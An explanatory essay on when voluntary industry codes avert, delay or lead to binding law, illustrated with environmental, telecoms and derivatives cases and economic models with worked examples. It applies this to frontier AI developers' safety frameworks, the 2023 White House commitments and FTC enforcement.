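# Voluntary industry codes as a substitute for binding law, and whether AI safety commitments fit the pattern

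## What does it mean for a voluntary code to replace a law?

A voluntary code is a written set of rules that several firms sign or follow although no law requires them to. Industries often adopt one when they expect legislation on the same subject, hoping to delay, weaken or prevent it. In March 1995, for example, six investment banks with more than 90% of the business in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as crude oil) promised to report their largest deals to federal regulators. They hoped to prevent a crackdown by Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995).

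Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made their own safety promises while legislators in California, Brussels and Washington have considered binding rules. People disagree about whether those promises delayed or prevented laws, or provided the content for later ones. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but some arises because people use words like "voluntary" and "preemption" to mean quite different things.

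### From one firm's pledge to co-regulation

Self-regulation here means rules that firms adopt for themselves, alone or through an industry body, without a legal duty to do so. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of consumer schemes, uses a broader definition that includes schemes firms are legally required to join. The narrower definition fits this question better because a firm that must join a scheme is already under a law. *The Penguin Companion to European Union* describes the political side of self-regulation as firms agreeing among themselves on arrangements "which might otherwise be subject to law".

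Self-regulation and law lie on a spectrum. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) classifies arrangements by how much the state is involved. They range from a promise by a single company to co-regulation, in which a statute sets the duty and a code, drafted with or by industry, sets out how to meet it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach costs |
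|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's pledge | The firm | The firm, unless it invites outsiders in | Reputation |
| Industry code | A trade association or a group of firms | Often nobody; sometimes the association or outside assessors | Bad publicity, at most expulsion from the association |
| Negotiated agreement | Government and industry together | An independent institute or a public authority | Usually the return of the law that the government held back |
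| Government-run voluntary programme | A public agency; firms take it or leave it | The agency or outside verifiers | Loss of the label, subsidy or tax relief |
| Co-regulation | The legislature sets the duty; industry drafts the code or helps to | A regulator | A legal penalty, in some trades the loss of a licence |

Each row covers a lot of variation. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environment programme, is an industry code in both Canada and France. In Canada, where it began in 1984, a team of four assesses each plant, and two of the four come from outside the industry. The trade association can expel a company that ignores the code, although by 1998 it had never done so. French firms report on themselves, under codes that their association only recommends. According to Börkey and Lévêque, the programmes differ because Canadian producers feared new legislation, boycotts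 and local opposition after a run of accidents at home and abroad, whereas the French industry had seen no recent disaster and expected no law. The background threat is an industry's sense of how likely a law is if it does nothing, and how strict that law would be. Codes with no such threat behind them may tend to be weak, though two countries are little evidence for a general rule.

Negotiated agreements vary just as much. The government generally promises not to legislate unless the industry misses its target. German constitutional law does not let the government sign such a deal, so ministers acknowledge it informally, for example at a press conference. In the Netherlands, each firm signs a contract that a civil court can enforce, and the authorities write the targets into the plant's licence.

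Even the government-run programmes, which sound the least strict, can carry penalties. In the 1990s, Danish firms that joined a voluntary scheme on greenhouse gases paid a reduced carbon tax. A firm that broke its commitments owed the full tax, including everything it had already saved.

Australian telecoms regulation is an example of co-regulation. The industry drafts its own consumer codes, but the Telecommunications Act 1997 requires it to consult the public and consumer representatives before the regulator will register one. The OECD also describes financial schemes that firms must join to hold an operating licence.

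The state is usually involved to some degree, even when it has no formal role. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019) borrows a five-step scale whose lowest step is "tacit" self-regulation, with no statutory backing and little explicit role for public authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, helped draft the derivatives pledge, which otherwise resembles this lowest step.

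### Two meanings of "preemption"

Economists say that an industry preempts a law when it averts the law by acting first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes self-regulation that "preempts political action", and the political science article *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* uses the word in the same sense. American lawyers use it to mean that federal law overrides state law. Both senses appear in arguments about AI, and one company could seek both kinds of preemption at once, hoping that its commitments will satisfy Congress while it asks Congress to override state laws.

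From here on, "forestalling" a law means averting, delaying or weakening it by acting first. Outside quotations and titles, "preemption" means only federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### Four things a code can do to a law

A code can block a law, so that legislators or ministers drop a measure they would otherwise have adopted. After German industry federations pledged in the mid-1990s to cut their energy use, the federal government announced that it would not introduce two ordinances, one on waste heat and one on energy audits.

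A code that delays a law looks at first much like one that blocks it. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, proposed a rule against "bill shock", meaning phone bills far larger than customers expected. The following year, the wireless industry's association revised its consumer code to give customers free alerts about their usage and international roaming. The commission put its rule on hold and reserved the right to act if companies broke the code. Whether the code delayed the rule or blocked it depends on what the commission does later, so nobody could have known at the time.

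A law can also pass but demand less of firms than it would have, as the Danish carbon tax did of those in the voluntary scheme. In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, Barth, Brau and colleagues distinguish two gains a firm may seek: a lower target, or more freedom in how it meets the target. A lower target leaves the public worse off, but more freedom may save the firm money without harming the public. A code that replaces detailed instructions with a choice of methods therefore does not necessarily weaken the law in a way that matters.

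A code can also lead to a law instead of replacing one, either by making the law more likely or by supplying its content. Turning a practice that firms already follow into a legal duty is called codification. For example, the American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, Congress later endorsed it, and by 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission had made it mandatory.

A voluntary code that fails can also lead to a binding law. In the early 1990s, many Americans found charges on their phone bills for information and entertainment lines that they had thought were free. Two trade associations that opposed government regulation drew up a plan that would have required companies to disclose every charge and banned misleading advertising. The plan and other voluntary efforts by phone companies did too little to stop the deception, and in 1992 Congress passed a law ordering the Federal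 Trade Commission to write binding rules.

One code can do several of these things at different times. The toy standard stayed voluntary for decades before it became compulsory, and in 1990 a historian would have called it successful self-regulation. While a code is voluntary, an accident or an election can raise the threat of legislation, and a firm that has already paid to comply may come to want its rivals bound by the same rules. Legislators also learn what is feasible. Stephen Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that political debate can hardly ever settle whether a standard is unaffordable, but that seeing companies already meet it should remove most doubts. Maurer is defending private standards, but a legislator can use the same argument for a statute.

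A single policy can both reduce and increase demand for a binding law. Thomas Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) describes how the George W. Bush administration pressed industries for voluntary climate pledges that would reduce the demand for mandatory limits. The administration also promised firms that cut their emissions early credit under any later mandatory scheme. Those credits would be worth something only if a law passed, so the firms that earned them had a reason to want one.

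A code replaces a law only if the law would have passed without the code, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. In Lyon's account of American climate policy in 1993, the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes early in the year and abandoned them by June in the face of fast and powerful opposition. Its voluntary programmes came later that year, after the taxes had already failed. But Lyon adds that the hope of a friendly voluntary programme can encourage an industry to fight a law harder, so the order of events does not rule out that the prospect of such programmes helped defeat the taxes.

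### The general case for and against

The best argument for self-regulation, made by Kidd (2022) in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, is that regulators cannot gather and use all the information that good rules need, and that firms inside the industry have the same problem less severely. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in 1995, said he had resisted a derivatives law because "frankly, I would not know precisely what to ask for". Codes are also quicker to write and change than statutes, and they shift much of the cost of monitoring from the state to the firms. They can cover areas that law cannot easily reach, such as cross-border trade, or advertising in countries where free-expression rights limit government restrictions. Firms may also follow a rule more willingly if they helped to write it.

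Lyon and his co-authors add that if a code falls short, citizens can still press for a law and will have saved their political resources to do so. That holds only if people still want the law once the code is in place.

But firms that write their own rules have an obvious conflict of interest. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed roughly a hundred sources and report that, in studies of food and alcohol marketing from several countries, industry's own standards tended to be weak. They also suggest that an undemanding code may attract many more firms, and that small improvements by many can add up to more than large improvements by a few. Kidd, a critic of government regulation, concedes that established firms are likely to write rules that protect them from competitors, and that self-regulation makes this problem worse.

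Voluntary codes also often lack sanctions. Most of the industry codes that Börkey and Lévêque surveyed set no numerical targets and made no provision for monitoring or penalties. Companies can perform poorly under such codes. In a 1999 study of American chemical companies, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that participants in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, performed worse on the environment than non-participants and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry later brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining companies, and that subsequent research suggests the programme improved. Industry bodies cannot always discipline their members, since antitrust law may forbid competitors to punish one another.

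Firms can also free-ride on a voluntary code, sharing its political benefit while leaving the cost to other firms. From 1985 the American Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls. The association could penalise only its own members, and the government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

The evidence for the benefits of voluntary codes seems weaker than the evidence for their faults. The OECD's consumer review rests on 23 case studies, most of them without independent evaluation, and it left out areas where self-regulation had not worked. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which did set out to assess results, judged environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and economic efficiency generally low. Laws also fail, so these findings don't prove that a law would have done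 better in any given case, but they do suggest that a code's value depends heavily on outside checks and penalties. King thinks the discipline in effective programmes comes from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. McEntaggart and colleagues agree that such a threat can get firms to start, but they found signs that monitoring without explicit threats may improve results more.

### The AI commitments

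Frontier developers are the companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework of this kind starts out as one firm's pledge, in the top row of the table, but governments have since built other arrangements around it. They differ enough that the label "voluntary" says little about any of them. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objects, for instance, to treating voluntary government review of new models as if it were self-regulation with independent checks (BBB National Programs runs schemes of the latter sort, so it has a stake in the distinction). The main events are these:

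- July 2023: AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- May 2024: developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
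- 2026: the White House pursues voluntary arrangements with frontier developers, among them a June executive order on access to models before release.

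## When does it pay an industry to restrain itself to avert a law?

A voluntary code costs its members money, so an industry that adopts one to avert a law must expect the law to cost more. Economists have modelled this choice mostly for pollution. In some models, firms cut emissions on their own to keep the public from campaigning for a law, and in others they strike a deal with a regulator who could ask for one. The reasoning should carry over to other kinds of restraint, although some of the assumptions fit factory emissions better than, for example, the testing of AI models.

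### Keeping the public out of politics

Maxwell and colleagues describe a game in three stages. The firms in an industry first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers, who buy the industry's product and suffer from its pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the result is a legal requirement to cut more than the firms already have. Finally, the firms compete in the market, each choosing how much to produce given its rivals' output.

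Firms that look ahead have to reason backwards from the last stage. Abatement raises their costs, which lowers profits and raises the product's price. Consumers therefore want abatement only up to a point, but in the cases relevant here they want more of it than the firms do.

Each consumer who campaigns pays a fixed cost *f* to become informed, find other consumers and agree on a strategy, and then pays *m* for lobbying. Firms also pay for lobbying, but the model sets their organising cost at zero because they are few and usually know what a rule would cost them.

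Consumers stay out of politics when

*U(V) ≥ U(T) − m − f*

Here *V* is the voluntary level of abatement, *T* is the total level consumers would get if they campaigned, and *U* is what a given level is worth to each consumer after paying the higher prices. The firms want to spend as little as possible, so they choose the *V* that makes the two sides of the inequality equal.

Suppose that a law would be worth $100 to each consumer, and that to get it each would have to spend $20 on lobbying and $30 on organising. A campaign would leave each consumer $50 better off, so a voluntary programme worth $50 to each of them is enough to prevent one. If organising costs rise to $50, a programme worth $30 is enough. At $80, consumers would gain nothing by campaigning even if the industry did nothing, so it does nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call consumers in this position "blockaded". Firms offer less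 as organising costs rise because they only have to match what the law is worth to consumers after the cost of getting it.

These figures leave out how voluntary abatement changes the contest over a law. Once firms have cleaned up a little, further abatement costs them more and matters less to consumers. If a campaign did start, firms would fight harder and consumers less hard, and the law would add less abatement than if the firms had done nothing. But it would usually still add some, so total abatement would be higher than without the voluntary effort. Voluntary abatement therefore also improves the outcome consumers can expect from campaigning, which firms must match to prevent a campaign. Firms can still forestall a law because each extra bit of voluntary abatement makes not campaigning more attractive by a larger amount than it does campaigning.

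If consumers can organise very cheaply, the voluntary programme that would satisfy them may cost firms more than a law would, even counting what the firms would spend on lobbying to soften it. Firms then abandon voluntary abatement and lobby instead. So as organising costs fall from a high level, voluntary abatement starts at zero, then rises, and may then drop suddenly back to zero. If lobbying alone would cost consumers enough, however, forestalling a law can be profitable for firms even when organising is free, and the drop need not happen.

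### Bargaining with a regulator

Many codes, such as the German and Dutch environmental agreements, come out of talks between an industry and a regulator. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled such talks in *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The background threat in their model is that a legislature will impose a law with probability *p* if the talks fail.

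To illustrate the bargain, suppose abatement of *a* units costs the industry *a*² and benefits the public by 20*a*. The net benefit, 20*a* − *a*², is greatest at *a* = 10, where it equals 200 − 100 = 100. Suppose also that the law, if it passes, would require exactly 10 units.

At *p* = 0.4, an industry that refuses to agree faces a 40% chance of a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 40. It will accept any agreement for which *a*² ≤ 40, or *a* up to √40, about 6.32. The regulator counts the public's benefit minus the industry's cost. It expects 0.4 × 100 = 40 from waiting for the law, so it will accept any agreement for which 20*a* − *a*² ≥ 40. The lowest such *a* is 10 − √60, about 2.25. The two sides can therefore agree on any *a* between about 2.25 and 6.32.

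At *p* = 0.8, both expected values rise to 80. The industry will now accept up to √80, about 8.94, and the regulator will accept no less than 10 − √20, about 5.53.

Bargaining power decides where in the range they settle. At *p* = 0.4, a regulator who can make a final offer will ask for 6.32, which leaves the industry no better off than if it had risked legislation. If the industry makes the final offer, it will propose 2.25, which costs it about 5 instead of an expected 40. For two equally strong bargainers, economists often use the Nash solution, the point that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

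| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Equal bargaining power | Most the industry accepts | Average abatement with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 4.33 | 6.32 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5.53 | 7.13 | 8.94 | 8 |

A stronger threat raises the whole range, as Segerson and Miceli found in general. But bargaining power can matter just as much. An industry that dominates the talks at *p* = 0.8 gives 5.53 units, less than the 6.32 a dominant regulator could get at *p* = 0.4. A weak code alone is therefore poor evidence that the industry faced a weak threat.

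The regulator would accept 2.25 units, even though waiting would bring 4 on average, because it counts the industry's savings as a gain. Those savings are large because costs rise steeply with abatement in this example, which makes a modest amount for certain much cheaper than a gamble between nothing and 10. A regulator that cared only about the public's benefit would hold out for at least 4 units at *p* = 0.4 and at least 8 at *p* = 0.8.

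Segerson and Miceli found that with one firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that it can reach the ideal level of abatement if the law is likely enough, though this is not guaranteed. In the example so far, the agreement can reach that level only if the law is certain. Suppose the law would also impose 25 in paperwork costs on the industry that an agreement avoids. At *p* = 0.8, the industry would then expect to lose 0.8 × (100 + 25) = 100 by refusing, so it could agree to the full 10 units of abatement.

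The probability *p* is fixed in this model, a serious simplification because firms can spend money to reduce it. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell later built a model in which *p* falls as the law becomes more expensive for polluters, presumably because they fight it harder. A legislator who makes a bill stricter to get a better code could therefore weaken the threat.

### Free-riding

An industry rarely acts as a single firm, and each member is tempted to free-ride on the restraint of the others.

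In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the temptation to free-ride is especially strong, because some firms' voluntary efforts soften the law for all of them even if the public does campaign. Suppose all firms but one abate at the highest level a united industry would choose. The remaining firm does better to abate nothing and let the campaign happen, since its rivals' abatement will still make the law milder. Free-riding thus lowers the maximum abatement an industry can sustain. But when a little abatement is enough to prevent a campaign, each firm may find it cheaper to do its part than to drop out and trigger one. Firms that cannot coordinate should therefore be able to avert a law only when the public finds it rather hard to organise.

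Free-riding can also weaken a negotiated agreement. Suppose there are ten identical firms, *p* is 0.4, and a deal requires each firm to abate 0.6 units, for a total of 6. The deal costs each firm 3.6. Without it, each has a 40% chance of paying 10 under the law, an expected cost of 4, so all ten gain from signing. But a firm that refuses while the others keep to the deal pays nothing, so each has an incentive to refuse.

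The regulator may tolerate this. Each firm that signs brings a benefit of 12 at a cost of 3.6, a net gain of 8.4, and waiting for the law is worth 40 to her. She will keep the deal if at least five firms sign, since five are worth 42 and four are worth only 33.6. Five firms could therefore sign while the other five free-ride, and abatement would fall from 6 units to 3. The five that sign have no reason to leave, because the deal would end if any one of them did.

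She could try to prevent this by announcing that the deal lapses unless all ten firms sign, which would make every firm's signature decisive. But if nine had signed, she would rather keep the deal than carry out her threat, and the tenth firm might guess this. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding among several firms can make an agreement less likely, and they examined how its terms change the incentive to free-ride.

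In theory, it is unclear whether codes should be rarer in industries with many firms. Free-riding should make them rarer, but the number of firms also affects how strict a law would be and how much restraint would be needed to avert it. Maxwell and colleagues cite Seema Arora and Tim Cason, who found that firms in less concentrated industries were more likely to take part in a voluntary American programme on toxic chemicals.

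### Are both sides better off?

Maxwell and colleagues argue that when firms forestall a law, both they and consumers end up better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had campaigned for it. This is almost true by definition for the firms, since they would not pay for a programme that lowered their profits.

Consumers would spend less on lobbying and end up with more total abatement if they campaigned against firms that had already cleaned up a little than if they campaigned against an industry that had done nothing. To prevent that campaign, the firms have to make consumers as well off as it would. Consumers who accept the programme must therefore be better off than if they had fought an industry that had done nothing.

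This proof requires that spending by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. If the effect were large, a voluntary programme could weaken the consumers' position so much that a campaign would yield less abatement than before, and the first step of the proof would fail.

Even when the condition holds, the result only compares the programme with the law that lobbying would have produced. That law is already too weak by the model's own standard, because consumers are numerous and each has little reason to contribute to the campaign for it. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary abatement can be even further from the ideal. In the earlier example, a programme worth $50 replaces a law worth $100. The programme reduces pollution less than the law would have, and consumers lose nothing only because they save $50 in campaign costs.

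Every consumer gains in the model when the campaign becomes unnecessary, but only because consumers in it are alike and would each have paid an equal share. In real politics, most people who benefit from a law never campaigned for it, so if a code averts the law, they lose its protection and save nothing. People also differ in how much protection they need. A modest code might satisfy those who are mildly worried about a chemical plant, leaving the people who live next to it unable to pay for a campaign alone.

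Consumers must also be able to see what they are getting. If they cannot, firms only have to appear to match the campaign's value, and an impressive promise may work as well as real abatement. Published emissions figures help consumers judge pollution cuts, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell how carefully a company had tested an AI model.

Maxwell and colleagues draw two policy lessons from the welfare result, and both depend on these assumptions. The first is to let competitors coordinate on abatement without fear of antitrust law. The second is not to subsidise consumer advocacy too generously, as American states may do when they pay for offices that represent consumers in disputes over utility prices. Subsidies can enable blockaded consumers to organise, but if organising becomes too easy, firms may give up on voluntary restraint and leave everyone with an expensive fight.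 This warning seems weak if the public cannot verify that firms are restraining themselves.

### If firms can break their promises

The welfare argument also requires that firms cannot go back on their promises. For example, Maxwell and colleagues suggest that a firm could bind itself by building a cleaner process into its plant, or by selling an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Most codes bind firms much less tightly, and an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework. Once the public has stopped paying attention, a firm may be able to stop keeping a promise, because people would have to organise all over again.

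*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies agreements that no court will enforce. A regulator who wants to improve public welfare negotiates with a polluter. If they reach no agreement, or the polluter breaks the one they reach, the regulator asks the legislature for a law. The legislature cares about both public welfare and campaign contributions, so the polluter can pay to have the law weakened.

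Suppose, with the numbers from the bargaining example, that the legislature gives equal weight to welfare and contributions. It costs the polluter least to get the law cut from 10 units to 5. Complying then costs it 25, and it must contribute another 25 to compensate legislators for the lost welfare, so the law costs it 50 in all. The polluter would therefore prefer a binding agreement of anything up to √50, or about 7.07 units, to the weakened law. The regulator would prefer anything between 5 and 7.07. If courts enforced agreements, there would always be one that both sides preferred to the weakened law, because the polluter would be willing to spend some of what it saved on lobbying on abatement.

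If no court can enforce its promise, the polluter compares the cost of keeping it now with the cost of a law later. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of cost due when the law would take effect. The polluter keeps its promise only if *a*² ≤ δ × 50. At δ = 0.8, it will meet a target of up to 6.32 units, which is still more than the law would require. At δ = 0.4, it will meet a target of no more than 4.47 units, and the regulator would do better to ask for the law.

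In Glachant's model the polluter will sign any agreement, however demanding. It complies if it finds the target acceptable, and otherwise uses the agreement to delay the law. The regulator therefore cannot tell from a signature whether the polluter will comply. It also does not know exactly how heavily the polluter discounts the future, and may knowingly accept some risk of a breach in return for a higher target.

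The legislature's openness to lobbying affects these agreements in two opposing ways. A legislature that is open to lobbying will pass a weak law, so even a modest agreement compares well with it. But a weak law is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement, so the polluter has less reason to keep its word. In the cases that Glachant worked out fully, an agreement improves most on the law when the legislature is neither very resistant nor completely open to lobbying. His later article, *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007), recommends using them selectively, depending on the sector and how much influence lobbyists have.

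### A regulator who can wait

Maxwell and colleagues leave out any regulator who could start the legislative process without a public campaign. Glachant points out that including such a regulator changes the case of the blockaded public, where organising is too expensive for consumers. The regulator can still ask for a law, so an industry that wants to avoid one has to offer some restraint.

*When Firms Self-Regulate*, however, analyses a firm that can commit itself before the regulator chooses what to do. This commitment improves welfare if the regulator can respond only with a mandatory rule, but reduces it if the regulator chooses to negotiate an agreement. A plausible reason is that a firm that has already done a little has less to fear from a law, so it can hold out for an easier deal.

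Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, combined self-regulation, public regulation and activist boycotts in one dynamic model. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves on the administrative costs of a public rule. It also causes delay, because the regulator has reason to wait in case the firm acts on its own, and the firm has reason to wait in case the regulator never acts. Where no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott.

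Delay can matter more than the terms of the eventual code. If the figures in the bargaining example are annual, the strictest agreement available at *p* = 0.4 is worth about 86 a year, compared with 100 for the law. A year of waiting with no abatement loses 100, about seven times the 14 or so lost each year under that agreement compared with the law.

### What the models predict

The models make different predictions about when a code should appear and what should happen to it later.

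| Model | When firms restrain themselves | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell and colleagues | When campaigning becomes cheaper, unless it becomes so cheap that firms prefer to fight; more readily if the firms can coordinate | Firms keep to the programme, and the public does not campaign |
| Segerson and Miceli | When a law becomes likelier; the code gets stricter as the probability rises | A law can follow if talks break down |
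| Glachant | When an agreement offers at least a delay, so firms sign even targets they will not meet | Firms that discount the future heavily break their promises, and the regulator seeks a law |
| Egorov and Harstad | Often after a period of waiting; around boycotts where no regulator is active | A regulator is spared the cost of a public rule |

Maxwell and colleagues tested their prediction against toxic emissions in American states. In all four models restraint holds off outside pressure, but in some other models it shows legislators that the industry can afford a rule, which makes them more likely to pass one.

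The best time to compare the models is when the threat of a law fades, for example after an election. If firms have truly bound themselves, their compliance should not change. If Glachant is right about agreements that courts do not enforce, compliance should slip, starting with firms that are short of money or do not expect to be in business for long.

An industry with no code is harder to interpret. Its critics may be too scattered to threaten it with a law, or so well organised that it has given up on averting the law through self-restraint and is fighting it directly. Lobbying records could help tell these situations apart, since critics too scattered to threaten the industry would not be spending anything on a campaign.

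## When does self-regulation make a law more likely?

A code may lead to the law it was supposed to prevent if legislators were holding back only because they feared the cost. Some firms want this, because a law would hurt their competitors more than it would hurt them.

### Showing that a rule is affordable

Governments often don't know what a rule would cost, and firms that dislike the rule have reason to exaggerate it. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) analyses how a firm might correct the government's estimate by complying before it has to.

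In the model, two firms make the same product and can use either a dirty process or a cleaner one that costs more. One firm is better at the clean process than the other. Both firms know what the clean process costs, but the government knows only that the cost may be low or high. It wants to require the clean process if the cost is low and leave the firms alone if it is high. Without more information, the government does nothing because it thinks a high cost is too likely.

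The efficient firm would gain from a law whether the cost is low or high, because its rival would pay more. The government therefore has no reason to believe the firm if it merely says the cost is low. To be convincing, the firm has to do something it would not do if the cost were high.

Here is a version of one of Denicolò's examples with rounder numbers. The price is $120 minus the number of units sold, and the dirty process costs nothing. The clean process costs the efficient firm either $6 or $15 a unit, and it always costs the rival $30 more than that. The efficient firm's yearly profits are then:

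| | Clean process costs $6 | Clean process costs $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the dirty process | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Only the efficient firm uses the clean process | $1,296 | $900 |
| A law makes both firms use the clean process | $2,304 | $2,025 |

Switching before the law passes costs the efficient firm $304 a year if the process is cheap and $700 if it is expensive. Once the law passes, the firm earns an extra $704 a year if the process is cheap and $425 if it is expensive. If it expects to wait one year for the law and then benefit from it for one year, it will switch early only if the process is cheap. A government that sees the firm switch can therefore conclude that the cost is low, and it passes the law.

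If the law would last three years, switching first is profitable even when the process is expensive, because the firm spends $700 to gain $1,275. The government therefore can no longer infer from a switch that the firm's costs are low. In the outcome that Denicolò considers most reasonable, a firm with high costs sometimes bluffs by switching, and the government only sometimes responds to a switch with a law. If each unit from the dirty process does $24 of harm and the government initially puts the chance of a low cost at 40%, it will pass a law that does more harm than good in about one case in six.

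Denicolò admits that this happens only under restrictive conditions. For example, the government has to be undecided because of the rule's cost. A legislature that opposes a rule on principle or because of campaign contributions will not change its mind when it learns that the rule is cheap.

A firm also shows the cost only of the measures it has taken. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework shows that developers can afford to publish one, which is a reason to require publication, but this doesn't show that it could afford to hold back a profitable model.

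### Binding competitors

Denicolò cites two cases in which a company that was ahead of its industry lobbied for a stricter law. In one, the oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol called EC-X during the 1980s. When California's air regulator drew up expensive fuel rules, the industry's association strongly opposed them, but Arco supported them and asked the regulator to base its 1996 standards on EC-X. The industry became more concentrated after the rules came in, so Arco may well have gained from its rivals' higher costs.

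In the mid-1980s, DuPont belonged to an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. It left the alliance and began to lobby for tighter limits on these chemicals. DuPont held patents on substitutes, and it gained substantial market power once the limits came into force.

The competitor may be a firm that has not yet entered the market. A law that raises unit costs leaves a newcomer less profit to cover its setup costs, which may be enough to keep it out. In the example above, a firm would earn about $2,756 a year with the market to itself, even with clean-process costs of $15 a unit, but $1,600 if it shared the market with an equally efficient newcomer and both used the dirty process. Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* (2011) likewise finds that companies act voluntarily to bring about regulation that keeps others out. This is not always bad for the public,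 because the regulator gets a better estimate of compliance costs.

In Urpelainen's model, only companies with low costs voluntarily install cleaner equipment. A legislator who assumes that the other companies could comply as cheaply will underestimate what a law would cost them.

Firms that can all comply equally well gain little from binding one another, unless some are free-riding or they fear new entrants. Leaders that split from their industry, as Arco and DuPont did, are therefore better evidence that firms want to bind their rivals than a code that every firm signs on the same day.

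### Tested rules and broken promises

A code can also make a law easier to write. Legislators can borrow definitions and procedures that firms have already tried, and an agency can hire people who have used them.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, made this argument about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped to refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, the form of safety framework that Anthropic adopted that year. He expected such policies to give regulators information about existing practice, to make serious precautions seem legitimate, and to build up the experience that many kinds of regulation need. He did not think they could replace regulation, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also presents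 them as a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will be insufficient. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

Christiano said that he was no expert on this question and relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more about policy. He also said he had mostly advocated the policies where the likely alternative was less action. If the alternative had been a strict law, the same policies might have had the opposite effect. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, for example, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less keen on strict environmental rules.

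Wording that comes from industry may favor industry. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that companies would lobby governments to enforce their own risk framework and ignore more comprehensive existing methods. A legislator who starts from the companies' text saves time but may never consider the risks it leaves out.

A code's failure can also lead to a law, as happened in 1992 after American phone companies' own efforts to stop deceptive charges failed. Opponents of regulation usually argue that the industry can manage on its own, and a public breach makes that hard to believe.

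Breaking a voluntary commitment can make a law more likely, but only if someone notices the breach and cares about it. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford uses this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to argue that companies can withdraw from commitments with little immediate consequence. Google changed its policy openly, which may cause less of a scandal than breaking it secretly.

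### Promises that existing law can enforce

Once a company makes a promise in public, breaking it may be illegal even if no law required the promise. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that it finds deception when three conditions hold:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers, whether or not it has actually misled anyone.
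- A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could be misled.
- The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The commission presumes that explicit claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers would not take seriously.

Days after seven AI companies made commitments at the White House in July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. The commitments included testing models internally and externally and reporting their capabilities and limitations. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary scheme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. States have nearly identical powers under their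 own consumer laws.

A 2012 case against Google shows the reach of this power and one of its limits. According to the FTC, Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place advertising cookies on their computers, and then did so. It had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members must follow a code of conduct. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting to breaking the law. But the FTC could demand a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, and the allegation about the industry code also rested on that order, according to JD Supra's *Google Settles Further Privacy Claims*. A company that breaks a promise for the first time generally faces no civil penalty under Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended a method the FTC had often used to recover money from first-time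 offenders.

The White House commitments are also hard to breach because they used words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". Kelley Drye replies that the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on ordinary people, and has won settlements over equally vague privacy policies. But Section 5 protects consumers from being misled about what they buy, so it fits less well if the people at risk never used the product, or if the promise appears in a technical document that few customers read.

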